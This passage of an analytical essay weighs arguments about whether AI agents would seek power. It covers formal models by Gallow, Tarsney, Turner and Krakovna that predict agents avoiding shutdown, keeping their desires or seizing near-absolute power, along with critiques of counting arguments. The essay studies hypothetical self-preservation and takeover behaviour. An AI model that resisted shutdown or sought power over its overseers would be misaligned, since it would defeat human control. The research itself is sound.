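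The score in bits has its own weakness, because it depends on how we divide up the argument. Suppose we combine the top and bottom rows into a single premise, that AI agents will have enough use for power to make seeking it worthwhile. This premise has a probability of 0.475 and a score of 1.07 bits, and W no longer has a score. Carlsmith warns of a related problem, that people may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so adding premises tends to lower the final figure.

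### W inside the other premises

Carlsmith's six premises don't include W, so adding up their bits doesn't measure how much they depend on it. A defender can argue that W matters much more than it seems to, because it is part of the case for other premises. Thorstad, although a critic, describes the argument this way. People defend premise 4 by saying that power is valuable to agents with many different goals, and premise 3 by saying that it is hard to find useful goals for which power would not be valuable.

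Suppose someone accepts Carlsmith's original figures and is 95% sure of W. If she learned that W was false, she might lower premise 3 from 40% to 5% and premise 4 from 65% to 30%, and leave the rest unchanged. (These lower figures are invented.) Her estimate of the risk of catastrophe would fall from 5.1% to about 0.3%. So almost the whole estimate depends on W, even though W isn't one of the six premises.

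But becoming certain of W would raise her estimate only to about 5.4%, because she was already nearly certain of it. Premises 3 and 4 together account for 1.9 of the 4.3 bits in Carlsmith's argument, and certainty about W would remove only about 0.07 of those 1.9 bits. Other doubts about the two premises would remain, such as whether training can get rid of dangerous tendencies and whether careless companies will deploy systems that still have them.

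She also shouldn't add W as a seventh premise with a probability of 95%. That would lower the total from 5.1% to 4.9%, but her figures for premises 3 and 4 already allow for the chance that W is false, so she would be counting the same doubt twice.

W makes an important difference to how we should think about premise 3. Carlsmith expects difficulty mainly because today's methods select systems for good measurable behaviour, and developers don't directly control or understand the resulting objectives. This would be a problem even if W were false. But if power helped with only a few goals, developers could make many mistakes about an agent's goals and cause only limited harm, as in the electricity grid failure. If power helps with most goals, nearly any mistake could leave an agent with some reason to seek power, so developers can't make it safe just by avoiding a short list of bad goals.

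Thorstad's objection applies to this argument too, because an agent may have some reason to seek power and still not seek it. An agent that cared slightly too much about green tea could get people to drink more of it if it ran the world. Whether it would try to take over depends on how much it cared about the tea, what else it cared about and what it expected to happen if it failed.

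## How much can be predicted about an agent whose goals are unknown?

Imagine an agent that has to choose between two doors. The first leads to a single outcome. The second leads to a room where the agent can pick any one of *k* other outcomes. We know nothing about the agent's goals except that it never values two outcomes equally, so each of the *k* + 1 outcomes is as likely as any other to be its favourite. It will take the first door only if its favourite is there, which has a probability of 1/(*k* + 1). So it takes the second door with a probability of

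*k*/(*k* + 1)

This is 2/3 if the second door offers two outcomes and 0.9 if it offers nine.

This is probably the best case for predicting an agent's behaviour without knowing its goals. We can be 90% sure which door the agent will take, although it might want anything. But we knew a great deal about its situation. It was certain to get whichever outcome it chose in the second room, opening the door had no downside, and we could count the outcomes. When these conditions don't hold, the prediction is weaker, and sometimes we can't make one.

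The agent at the doors is a random agent, meaning a rational agent whose preferences we treat as a random draw that favours no outcome over another. The draw represents our ignorance and needn't describe how anyone builds AI systems. (Whether real systems resemble random agents is a separate question.)

### Two models of ignorance

Gallow and Tarsney both use random agents, and both assume that the agent maximises expected utility. But they make different assumptions about the draw.

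Gallow makes three assumptions about the agent's desires. First, we expect each possible outcome to satisfy the agent equally well. Second, each outcome is as likely to be better than expected for the agent by a given amount as it is to be worse by that amount. Third, learning how much the agent likes one outcome gives us no information about how much it likes another. For some results, he also assumes that the values the agent assigns to outcomes all come from the same bell curve.

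Tarsney assumes less about the pattern of the agent's preferences. The assumptions are that swapping the utilities of any two outcomes gives an equally probable agent, that no range of preferences has zero probability, and that an agent indifferent between all outcomes has probability zero, because it has no goals.

Suppose an agent finds three of four outcomes wonderful and one terrible, and we don't know which is the terrible one. Tarsney allows us to assume that nearly all agents are like this, since this assumption favours no particular outcome. Gallow doesn't, because each outcome would then have a 75% chance of being better than its average value and a 25% chance of being worse.

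Gallow and Tarsney also disagree about what an agent might care about. In Gallow's main results, Sia, his imagined superintelligent agent, can care about her actions as well as their outcomes. If she wants to calculate the digits of pi, for example, she might dislike stopping to conquer the world. Tarsney leaves such preferences out. He admits that if agents could have them, we could never be certain that an agent would choose more power, since it might hate seeking power. But he suggests that if we know nothing about the agent's preferences, we should think it no more likely to hate seeking power than to enjoy it, so power might still be the more likely choice.

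### One-off choices

Gallow proves that when Sia makes a one-off decision, a Sia with random desires is exactly as likely to prefer the first of any two available acts as the second. This is because every set of desires has a mirror image, in which each world that was better than average becomes worse than average by the same amount. The mirror image always reverses her preference between the two acts, and Gallow's assumptions make it as probable as the original.

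If Sia could only seize power or carry on working, and each were a single act with fixed prospects, the probability that she seizes power would therefore be 50%. Giving her more options can't raise that probability, because seizing power can be her best option only if she prefers it to carrying on working. The same reasoning applies to every other act, so no act in a one-off decision can have more than a 50% chance of being chosen.

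Gallow also proves that if Sia can care about her acts and has *n* of them available, she chooses any given one with a probability of at least 1/2^(*n*−1). That is 25% for three acts, 12.5% for four and about 0.2% for ten.

If seizing power is one of three acts open to Sia, the probability that she will do it is between 25% and 50%. The lower limit is less alarming than it may sound, because it applies equally to any other act on the list, such as watering the plants, and it drops quickly if we describe her options more finely. With ten acts, we can say only that the probability of seizing power is between 0.2% and 50%.

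Within these limits, Gallow finds a bias towards acts that leave less to chance. If an act has one certain result, its value to Sia is the value of that result, which may be very high or very low. If it has many possible results, its expected value is an average, in which good and bad results partly cancel out. An act with one certain result is therefore more likely to be either the best or the worst of Sia's options.

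The bias toward acts that leave less to chance is modest. In Gallow's illustration with three acts, Sia has a 38% chance of choosing the one that leaves least to chance, and 33% and 29% chances of choosing the others. On his bell-curve assumption, if one act has a certain result and two others each have four equally likely results, Sia would choose the first about 40% of the time, compared with 33% if there were no bias.

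It is also unclear whether this bias makes Sia more likely to seek power. She couldn't know beforehand what she would choose after making herself more intelligent, so doing that might leave more to chance. A plan to get rid of humanity might depend on how people reacted, which would be hard to predict even if the world became very predictable once they were gone.

### Choices that lead to more choices

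The second door is more attractive than a one-off act because it leads to another choice. Philosophers disagree about how a rational agent should handle a series of choices, and Gallow considers two views. A *resolute* agent picks the best overall plan at the start and sticks to it. A *sophisticated* agent works out what it would choose at each later stage and takes that into account when choosing now.

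He shows that both kinds of agent are biased towards having more choices later. Suppose someone offers Sia a different prize each day for ten days. The game ends when she accepts one, and if she refuses the first nine she gets the tenth. She has ten possible plans, one for each prize, and she accepts the first day's prize in only one of them. If Sia is resolute and each plan is equally likely to be her favourite, she has a 90% chance of waiting on the first day. If she is sophisticated, she compares the first prize with the best of the other nine, and again has a 90% chance of waiting. Both answers are the same as for the door with nine outcomes.

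The bias towards keeping one's present desires has a similar explanation. Suppose Sia can either keep her desires and then choose between prizes *a* and *b*, or change them so that she will certainly choose *a*. Changing them gets her one fixed world, while keeping them gets her whichever of two worlds she likes better. Gallow concludes that she is more than 50% likely to keep them, and if the values of all three worlds come from the same distribution, the probability is exactly 2/3. He expects this to carry over to many other decisions, but not all.

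His reasoning assumes that Sia judges the change by the desires she has now. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* questions whether rationality requires this. An agent that has given up a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to take the means to a goal it has.

A bias towards having more choices is different from a bias towards survival. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe option, which guarantees her survival but ends the game and leaves her nothing more to choose, or play Russian roulette, which has a one in six chance of killing her. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Suppose the game has at most ten rounds. Sia then has eleven possible plans, because she can take the safe option in any one of the ten rounds or never take it. Ten of these plans begin with roulette, so if she is equally likely to choose any plan, she has a 91% chance of playing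 roulette in the first round.

When Gallow posted a draft of the paper on the AI Alignment Forum, a commenter objected that none of his models included anything like the actions on Bostrom's list, such as gaining resources or improving technology. The commenter imagined an agent that could make a million small changes to the world, or could first improve its technology and then make 999,999 larger changes. A random agent is as likely to prefer any particular plan of the first kind as any particular plan of the second. But the commenter asked whether the agent's favourite of all the available plans would probably begin with improving technology.

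The commenter is right that these are different questions, as the two doors show. The agent is equally likely to prefer the outcome behind the first door or outcome five behind the second. Yet it has a 90% chance of taking the second door, because nine plans begin with it. Gallow's results about later choices allow for this, but they don't settle the commenter's case. Gallow replied that two biases would oppose each other in that case. Plans that begin by gaining power might be more numerous, but they would also be less predictable. He didn't know which bias would be stronger.

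Other commenters objected to Gallow's assumption that an agent's attitudes to different outcomes are unrelated. Suppose Sia can install one of two thermostats, each with ten settings. One ranges from 20 to 21 degrees and the other from 5 to 35. Gallow's bell-curve assumption implies that she is equally likely to choose either, because each offers ten outcomes. But an agent that likes 20.1 degrees will probably like 20.2 about as much. If Sia likes all the narrow thermostat's settings equally, it effectively offers one outcome, while the wide one offers ten. She would then choose the wide one with a probability of about 10/11.

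This helps the defenders of W, because resources and technology often let an agent make bigger changes without giving it more acts to choose from. But it also shows how much the forecast depends on which outcomes we treat as really different, and an agent's goals partly determine that.

### Moving the same rewards around

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses the usual kind of reinforcement learning model. An agent moves between a finite number of states and gets a reward in each. It may weight later rewards less than earlier ones. A policy is a rule for what to do in every state, and it is optimal if no other policy would get the agent more reward overall.

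In one example, the agent can begin by shutting down, entering a room on the left, or entering a room on the right. It can't reverse any of these choices.

| First move | What the agent can do afterwards | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down | Nothing: it stays shut down for ever | 0.50 |
| Left | Stay in one state, or alternate between that state and another | 0.59 |
| Right | Stay in either of two states, or alternate between them | 0.67 |

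The last column gives their measure of power, which is roughly how well an agent could do from a given position, averaged over all the reward functions it might have. The measure leaves out the reward for the agent's current state, because the agent can't affect it. The figures assume that each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, that a reward one step later counts for 90% as much, and that the agent in either room has reached a state where it can stay. One such random number averages 0.5, and the larger of two averages 0.67. The left room's figure falls between these because the agent can visit the room's second state only every other step.

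Turner and colleagues prove two theorems about examples like this, one about power and one about behaviour. By the first theorem, if everything the agent could do from position A is also possible from position B after we swap the names of some states, then B gives at least as much power as A for most reward functions. By the second, if two actions lead to separate regions and one region contains a copy of the other in this sense, then entering the larger region tends to be optimal.

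Here, "most" and "tends" refer to a count of the versions of a reward function that can be made by moving the same rewards to different states. For any reward function, at least as many of these versions favour the larger region as favour the smaller one. For example, if an extremely patient agent will end up either shut down or in one of the two states on the right, and these three outcomes are worth 0, 1 and 5 in some order, there are six possible orders. Shutdown gets the 5 in two of them and a state on the right gets it in the other four, so the agent goes right in 2/3 of cases, as in the example of the two doors.

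Turner and Prasad Tadepalli strengthen the result in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). The earlier theorem implied that if an agent cares about its long-run average reward, avoiding shutdown is best for at least half of the versions of any reward function. They raise this to at least three-quarters in the same small example. The bound is *k*/(*k* + 1), with *k* = 3 because the rooms contain three states where the agent could stay. They suggest that in Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best for the player's character to die immediately. In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner summarises this work and writes that power-seeking becomes more common as more power is at stake.

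To forecast what the agent will do, we have to treat each version of the reward function as equally likely to be the agent's. We can then be at least 50% sure that the agent will prefer the larger region to the smaller one, not counting ties, but the general theorem doesn't guarantee a higher probability. In the example with the two rooms, an agent that cares only about its next reward is equally likely to go left or right, because all the extra options on the right come later.

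The count also depends on how the model divides the world into states, and Thorstad exploits this in an example called Dreamland. The theorems are about keeping options open, whereas the worry is usually about taking things from people. Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but Thorstad points out that they give little argument for this.

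### How much more likely?

Tarsney distinguishes three strengths of instrumental convergence. Suppose an agent has to choose between two positions, one of which gives it more power by some measure. Power is *weakly* convergent if every random agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the other. It is *strictly* convergent if every random agent is more likely to choose the more powerful position than the other, and *absolutely* convergent if every random agent chooses it with probability 1.

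He then defines four ways one position can give more power than another. All of them compare the sets of lotteries the agent could bring about from each position, where a lottery assigns a probability to each outcome.

| Kind of power | What the more powerful position offers | Chance that a random agent chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Every lottery the other position offers, and at least one more | Above 50% |
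| Interiority | Every lottery the other position offers, with room to shift the probabilities a little in any direction | 100% |
| Permuted inclusion | The same as inclusion, but only after we swap some of the outcomes | At least 50% |
| Permuted interiority | The same as interiority, but only after we swap some of the outcomes | Above 50% |

The first row looks more informative than it is. Suppose one restaurant serves 99 dishes, and another serves the same 99 and one more. A random diner has a 1% chance of liking the extra dish best, in which case she goes to the second restaurant. Otherwise it doesn't matter where she eats, and she tosses a coin. The probability that she chooses the longer menu is

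0.01 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505

If the menus had two and three dishes instead, the probability would be 2/3. Both figures count as "more likely than not", and Tarsney's theorem sets no minimum margin above 50%. Moving from 50% to 50.5% takes far less evidence than the smallest amount Good thought people could perceive, so a 50.5% forecast is practically the same as having no idea.

Interiority allows a much firmer prediction. Suppose that in one position each of three outcomes has a 1/3 chance, whatever the agent does. In the other, the agent can raise the chance of any outcome it likes to 1/2, leaving 1/4 for each of the others. Every agent that isn't indifferent between all three outcomes will choose the second position. But, as Tarsney admits, real choices rarely meet the definition of interiority.

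Permuted inclusion lets us compare positions that lead to different outcomes, as the two doors do, but it gives a weaker guarantee. Tarsney demonstrates this with a choice between going up and going down. Going up gives outcome A a chance of 1/2, B 1/3 and C 1/6. Going down lets the agent choose between two lotteries. One gives A 1/3, B 1/2 and C 1/6, and the other gives A 1/6, B 2/3 and C 1/6.

If we swap A and B, the lottery from going up becomes one of the two from going down, so going down gives more power in this sense. But C has a 1/6 chance in every lottery, so the agent only has to compare A with B. It goes up if it prefers A and down if it prefers B. The forecast is exactly 50%, because the extra lottery attracts only agents that would have gone down anyway.

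### When we can't say which option gives more power

All four definitions leave many pairs of positions unranked. Tarsney proves that no definition can give every position a score so that a random agent is always more likely to choose the higher-scoring one. The proof uses a choice we can call Veto or Boost.

Suppose there are four possible outcomes. If the agent chooses Veto, it can rule out one of them, and the other three then have a chance of 1/3 each. If it chooses Boost, it can give one outcome a chance of 1/2, and the other three then have a chance of 1/6 each. The table shows the expected utility of each option for two kinds of agent.

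| Agent | Veto | Boost |
|---|---|---|
| Easily pleased: three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easily pleased agent only wants to avoid the one bad outcome, and Veto lets it do that. Boost would still leave a 1/6 chance of that outcome. The hard-to-please agent only wants the one good outcome, and Boost gives it a 1/2 chance instead of 1/3.

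Neither description favours any particular outcome, because the exceptional one could be any of the four. We could therefore be completely ignorant, in Tarsney's sense, of what an agent wants and still be almost certain that it is easily pleased, and so will choose Veto. Or we could be almost certain that it is hard to please, and so will choose Boost. We can't be fully certain of either, because his conditions don't allow us to rule out any preferences completely. Whichever option a score ranks higher, it makes the wrong prediction about one of these kinds of agent.

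Tarsney considers scoring a position by how probable the agent could make each set of outcomes, averaged over all the sets. Veto and Boost both score about 0.65 on this measure. Treating them as tied implies that an agent is equally likely to choose either, which is wrong for both kinds of agent.

Under Gallow's assumptions, the probability that an agent chooses Veto is exactly 50%. An agent chooses Veto whenever its two middling outcomes are together worth more to it than its best and worst outcomes combined. The assumptions also make every agent as probable as its mirror image, which makes the opposite choice.

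So three people who know equally little about *which* outcomes an agent wants could give Veto a probability of nearly 100%, nearly 0% or 50%, because each assumes something different about the pattern of its preferences, such as whether it finds most outcomes good or bad. A more neutral definition of power wouldn't remove the need for such assumptions, because the best way to use power depends on that pattern.

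### Near-absolute power

Tarsney makes an exception for absolute power, which would let an agent bring about any outcome it liked with certainty. Both the easily pleased agent and the hard-to-please one would then get a utility of 1, so we would not need to know which kind we had. No position could be better for any agent, and most would be worse. Nobody will ever have absolute power, but being able to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty would be almost as attractive.

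This is why he thinks instrumental convergence is more predictive if some AI systems will have a good chance of overwhelming everyone else. Even then, he says, an agent might not seek power if it already had very good prospects or if the downsides of trying were too great. If AI agents will instead have many powerful rivals, and pursuing power is dangerous and gets in the way of other good things, he thinks we may be able to predict relatively little about their behavior from the usefulness of power.

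Having absolute power doesn't require taking power from anyone else either. Tarsney imagines some friends ordering a pizza together. They all like mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so meek that if anyone suggested different toppings, the rest would agree. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza without having taken it from the others. Power becomes a source of conflict when people want different things and won't give way. We therefore have to assume some conflict of this kind to get from the attraction of power to H, the forecast that AI agents will seek power against their overseers' wishes.

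Tarsney leaves the effects of risk for future research, but a simplified case is easy to work out. Suppose an agent's utilities for different outcomes are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, which he mentions as one possible assumption. If the agent stays where it is, it can choose freely among *m* outcomes. If it tries to get near-absolute power, it succeeds with probability *q* and can then get an outcome worth almost 1. If it fails, it gets 0.

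Trying is therefore worth about *q*. The agent will try only if everything it could have by staying is worth less than *q*. Each of the *m* outcomes has a probability of *q* of being worth less than *q*, so the probability that all of them are is *q* multiplied by itself *m* times, or

*q*^*m*

| Chance that the attempt succeeds | One outcome available by staying | Three | Ten |
|---|---|---|---|
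| 99% | 99% | 97% | 90% |
| 90% | 90% | 73% | 35% |
| 50% | 50% | 12.5% | 0.1% |

When success is almost certain, a random agent will probably try for near-absolute power even if it already has ten outcomes to choose from. But if there is a one-in-ten chance of failure, it will usually stay where it is, because the best of its ten outcomes is worth about 0.91 on average. If the odds of success are even, it will hardly ever try. In all three cases, the agent would prefer near-absolute power to its present position if gaining it carried no risk.

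These percentages depend on how we drew the utilities. An agent that is hard to please and can't get the one outcome it wants by staying will try no matter how small the chance of success, while an easily pleased agent that already has a good outcome available won't accept any risk. We can learn something about *q* and *m* by studying the agent's position, but we would have to know something about its goals to know how easily it would be satisfied with what it already has.

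## Do facts about possible goals carry over to trained AI systems?

Developers train an AI system by repeatedly adjusting it to do more of what they reward, rather than picking its goals at random. Suppose someone argues that a particular trained system probably favours power because most possible goals do. They are inferring how likely training is to produce a goal of that kind from how many such goals there are.

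A short calculation separates the two. Imagine 100 possible goals, and say that a goal favours power if an agent with that goal would seek power against its overseers' wishes. (This is already a stronger condition than the one in W, which only requires power to be useful.) If 95 of the 100 goals favour power, then

odds that the system favours power = (95 / 5) × *r*

where *r* is how likely training is, on average, to produce any one of the 95 goals, divided by how likely it is to produce any one of the other five. If training is equally likely to produce every goal, *r* is 1 and the system has a 95% chance of favouring power. If training is 19 times as likely to produce any given one of the five, the chance is 50%. If it is 100 times as likely, the chance is 16%.

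Counting goals gives us the 95 and the 5, but not *r*. People who argue from the count alone assume, often without noticing, that *r* is close to 1.

### Equal shares of what?

That assumption comes from the principle of indifference, the rule that you should give every possibility the same probability unless you have a reason to favour some of them. But the rule gives different answers depending on how you divide up the possibilities. An online essay, *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox.

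An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle, with its corners touching the circle. If you draw a straight line at random from one point on the circle to another, how likely is it to be longer than a side of the triangle? The answer is 1/3 if you pick the two end points at random, 1/2 if you pick a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if you pick a random point inside the circle and make it the middle of the line. Each method spreads the probability evenly, but over something different. The essay concludes that the question has no correct answer until someone specifies how the line is drawn.

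Goals are harder to count than lines in a circle. We could count the sentences that describe a goal, the computer programs that score outcomes, or the settings of a neural network that would make it behave as if it had the goal. If we spread probability evenly over one of these, it will be uneven over the others.

Belrose and Pope (2024) reject the principle of indifference altogether in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They say the principle seems to work for dice only because people make dice so that each face comes up equally often. If you spread your credence evenly over every angle at which a die could come to rest, you would expect it almost never to lie flat.

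Belrose and Pope also discuss a milder view, from the philosopher Michael Huemer, that we may spread our credence evenly over whatever *explains* an outcome, such as the details of a die throw, but not over the outcome itself. They think people who count goals implicitly treat goals as the basic explanation of behaviour, as if an AI system had a slot for its goal and a separate engine for achieving whatever was in the slot. They themselves think talk of an AI system's goals only summarises its behaviour. But the counting argument has a problem even if goals are real and explain behaviour. Training explains the goals, so on Huemer's view we should start with the details of training and work out which goals they lead to.

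### Dreamland

Thorstad's Dreamland example applies the same difficulty to the theorems about shutdown. In those theorems, most reward functions favour going into a room over shutting down, because shutdown is a single state and the rooms contain several. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with a large network of states. The agent can move between any two states in the network but can never leave it, and each state stands for a harmless internal process such as counting sheep.

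Suppose an extremely patient agent will settle in whichever state it likes best, and the rooms contain three states where it could settle. With a single shutdown state, the agent has a 3/4 chance of going into a room. If we replace the shutdown state with a Dreamland of 97 states, it has a 97% chance of going into Dreamland. The prediction has reversed, even though the rooms are the same and people are just as safe from an agent counting sheep in Dreamland as from one that is switched off.

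Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorems with two options. They can accept that most agents would choose Dreamland, in which case developers could remove the danger by giving their agents a Dreamland and teaching them about it. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would see that the dream states are all much the same and value Dreamland about as much as being shut down. Thorstad is very sympathetic to the second answer, but it means we can't predict what an agent will do by counting states.

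A defender could reply that we should count only outcomes that agents are likely to value differently. This seems right, and the outside world surely offers more variety than a machine that counts sheep. But the forecast then depends on what agents care about. An agent that cared only about finishing today's assigned work would be indifferent to most of the outside world's variety too.

### Helping an old lady across the road

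Thorstad's other objection would apply even if everyone agreed on how to count. The theorems compare an agent's actual values with the values it would have if we assigned the same numbers to different outcomes. He doubts that we can learn much from this comparison about what the agent will do, since the agent acts on its actual values.

The comparison could still matter if the agent might easily have ended up with the relabelled values. Thorstad tests this idea on himself. He can help an old lady cross the road, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. Swapping the numbers gives us someone who would rather rob her. If he could also blackmail her (−150) or murder her (−500), there would be 24 ways to assign the four values to the four outcomes, and a crime would come out best in 18 of them. But nobody thinks there was a 75% chance that Thorstad would grow up to be a criminal,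 or that the chance would rise if we thought of more crimes. His upbringing and his ability to learn right from wrong made the decent values far more likely than the others.

He thinks something similar could be true of an AI agent that accepts being shut down. Most relabellings of its values would make it resist, but it might not have got its values by luck. It could reliably conclude that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity even if its training data and moral learning were far from perfect.

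This is a strong objection to treating the count as a forecast, but it is weaker as reassurance about AI because it relies on a comparison with a human being. Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, argues in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) that human decency depends on complicated machinery in the brain, and that raising an AI system like a child wouldn't be enough to give it that machinery. As with GPT-4o's answer about curing cancer, an agent might also learn what is right without wanting to do it. If so, *r* could be close to 1 for an AI agent even though it was nowhere near 1 for Thorstad. But Bensinger's claim is about brains and training, and we can't support it by counting relabellings.

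### Goals that fit the training

One way to bring training into the mathematics is to count only the goals that training leaves open. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) defines the *training-compatible goal set*, which contains every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in training was the best possible. Its example is CoinRun, a video game that rewards the agent for reaching a coin. In training the coin is always at the end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" both fit the agent's behaviour. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

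Krakovna and Kramar then consider a new situation in which the trained agent can shut down or carry on. They prove that most training-compatible goals favour carrying on. The proof works by swapping rewards, and an example with invented numbers shows how.

Suppose the agent would get a one-time reward of 5 for shutting down. If it carries on, it can go to any of three other states and keep coming back, which it values as much as ten visits. The rewards per visit are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, so carrying on is worth at most 3, and the agent shuts down. If we swap the reward for shutting down with the reward for the first of the three states, carrying on is worth 50 and shutting down is worth 0.1. The new goal fits the training as well as the old one, because in training the agent visited neither of the two states whose rewards were swapped.

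We could have made the swap with any of the three states. For every goal that favours shutting down, there are therefore at least three that favour carrying on. With *n* such states, the share of training-compatible goals that favour carrying on is at least

*n*/(*n* + 1)

This is the same formula as for the agent with two doors. More states count in this way as the agent becomes more patient.

Krakovna and Kramar need to assume that the agent learns a goal, gives enough weight to future rewards, and operates in a world with a finite number of states and actions. They also need to assume that rewards are never negative. This last assumption matters because an agent that lost a point for every hour it ran would have a good reason to shut down.

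Two further assumptions matter most. The first is that training picks a goal at random from the compatible set, with every goal equally likely, which applies the principle of indifference to a smaller set. The second is that the agent can't get from the new situation to any state it visited in training, so training puts no limits on the rewards in the new situation. Krakovna and Kramar have narrowed down the goals, but not in the part of the world where the agent makes its choice, so the calculation gives the same result as it would for an untrained agent. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper about whether AI systems would treat human override as a cost, says the proof moves the idealisation rather than removing it. Tarsney argues more generally that a theorem that needs substantial assumptions about an agent's goals or environment gives only limited support to the claim that power is useful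 for a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations.

Turner, who had proved the earlier theorems with his colleagues, objected to the random draw in an online discussion of the paper. He had studied a neural network that steers a mouse through mazes to find cheese. In training, the cheese was always somewhere in the top-right corner. The goal of reaching the bottom-left square in every *new* maze would fit this training perfectly, and so would a vast number of other strange goals. If training picked evenly among all the goals that fit, the mouse would be very unlikely to head for the top-right corner or the cheese in new mazes. But it tended to do one or the other. Turner had predicted this from the idea that systems acquire motivations related to whatever earned them rewards.

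The mouse's behaviour was very improbable if training draws evenly from the compatible goals and fairly probable on Turner's alternative, so it is strong evidence against the even draw. Krakovna agreed that we usually can't predict from the compatible set what an agent will do in new situations, but thought we could still predict that it would tend to seek power. Whether the mouse wants cheese or wants to be in the corner, it would presumably find power useful. This reply is reasonable, but it restates W for a more realistic set of goals. Turner said he still thought power-seeking was reasonably likely, and objected only to this argument for it.

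### Are the plans themselves dangerous?

Bensinger counts plans rather than goals, and he thinks this makes the AI system's motives much less important. His example of a very hard task is inventing a way to run a detailed copy of a human brain quickly on a computer. He thinks that if someone picked a plan at random from all those that would succeed, weighting them by length, carrying it out would very probably kill everyone.

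He writes that the danger is "in the task itself", for three reasons. A plan that succeeds at such a hard task usually involves gaining knowledge and technology that could be used for many other dangerous things. A plan is also more likely to succeed if it gathers as many resources as possible and eliminates threats. And people are both a resource, because we are made of useful atoms, and a threat, because we could build a rival AI.

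In January 2026 Turner replied that this argument is not about instrumental convergence, and he renamed it *success-conditioned convergence*. It is the claim that most *plans* that achieve some very hard goal involve dangerous behaviour, whereas instrumental convergence is a claim about most *goals*.

Bensinger's claim about plans is more informative than W because it directly concerns harm to people. It is also much less certain than W, so establishing it could change people's minds far more.

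Turner mainly argues, however, that we can't use either kind of convergence to predict what an AI system will do until we say how the system chooses its plans. He imagines himself in a hallway with a room of bananas at one end and a room of apples at the other, each behind a one-way door. The building prevents him from eating both kinds of fruit, whatever he wants, but it doesn't determine which door he takes, if any.

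Suppose 1,000 plans would produce the brain copy, and 990 of them are dangerous. If an AI system is equally likely to choose any of them, it has a 99% chance of choosing a dangerous one. If it is 1,000 times as likely to choose each safe plan as each dangerous one, the chance is 9%. Saying that the system picks plans at random, even with an adjustment for length, is therefore an assumption about the system, just as saying that it dislikes lying would be.

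The world does determine what Turner calls the *alignment tax*, which is how much success an AI system would have to give up to be safe. If the best dangerous plan has a 90% chance of working and the best safe plan has an 80% chance, the tax is ten percentage points. A system that chooses plans only by their chance of success will take the dangerous one, and a system that rules out dangerous plans will fail twice as often.

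If a task can't be done safely, as in Turner's example of torturing everyone forever, the danger comes from the task itself. If safe plans are as good as dangerous ones and just as easy to find, any danger comes from how the system chooses. Most tasks are somewhere in between, so we have to know how much worse or harder to find the safe plans are, and whether the system will choose one anyway.

After claiming that the danger is in the task, Bensinger does make an assumption about how AI systems choose plans. He expects current methods to produce systems whose plans are more like random successful plans than like those of a civilisation of brilliant human beings, though he concedes in a footnote that neither is a particularly good approximation. He argues that we trust powerful plans because human beings usually make them, and that AI systems don't share the traits all humans have in common.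 This is a reason to distrust an AI system's plans, but it doesn't justify treating them as random draws from the set of successful plans.

Turner describes a weaker claim as a valid conjecture that someone might make. The claim is that training a system hard for success will by default make it choose dangerous plans, largely because there are so many dangerous plans. Because this is a claim about training, evidence about training could confirm or refute it.

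### Gas in two containers

One reader of Turner's article thought he had set too high a standard for counting arguments. The reader argued that counting always involves some assumption about how things get selected, but can still give the right answer. For example, if someone shuts an open door between two equal containers of gas, counting the possible arrangements of particles correctly predicts that the left container will almost certainly not hold more than 55% of them.

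With 100 particles the chance is about 14%. With 10,000 it is less than one in 10²², and a real container holds far more particles than that. We get this answer just by counting the arrangements of particles and seeing that very few are so uneven. We have no reason to doubt the forecast for an ordinary person closing an ordinary door just because a device could, in principle, track every particle and open and close the door at the right moments to trap most of them on the left. The commenter thought the same *might* be true of AI systems and dangerous plans. It might not be, but pointing out that an AI system could in principle favour safe plans doesn't settle the matter.

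I think this is the best defence of counting. Turner accepted part of it, and said that how much an AI system's way of choosing matters depends on the task and its alignment tax. So we need to ask why counting works for gas.

The prediction works because the particles collide so often that their starting positions soon stop mattering, and because nothing pushes them towards one side. People have also tested it many times. A strong pump between the containers would make the prediction wrong, even though the number of possible arrangements would be the same.

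AI training would be like the gas if it didn't push a system towards or away from seeking power. This is most plausible for behaviour in situations quite unlike anything in training, where developers never had a chance to reward or penalise it. Training would be more like the gas with a pump if lessons from familiar situations carried over to new ones. It could also push a system towards seeking power, for example if developers rewarded ambitious results and didn't notice how the system got them.

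### Is there a pump?

In some cases we know that training favors some functions over others. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment in which a neural network learned to add pairs of four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible examples. A network could get all 992 right and give any answers to the rest, so the number of functions that fit the examples has more than 430 million digits. Almost all of these functions are useless at addition. If training were equally likely to pick any of them, we could be more certain that the network would fail than that a gas will spread out. But such networks do learn to add pairs they have never seen.

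Belrose and Pope use this as a parody of the counting argument about AI, since it has the same form and reaches a false conclusion. They also report that researchers deliberately trained networks to do well on their training examples and badly on everything else. These networks were often very similar to the ones ordinary training produces, so bad networks exist close to the good ones, but ordinary training doesn't produce them.

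In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges makes a similar comparison with creationism. Creationists sometimes count the possible sequences of amino acids in a protein, note that hardly any would work, and conclude that proteins can't have evolved. But natural selection doesn't make every sequence equally likely. In the comments under *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, its writer makes the same point about legs. Of all the possible genomes that would produce something at least as clever as a mouse, almost none would give it legs, yet legs are common among clever animals.

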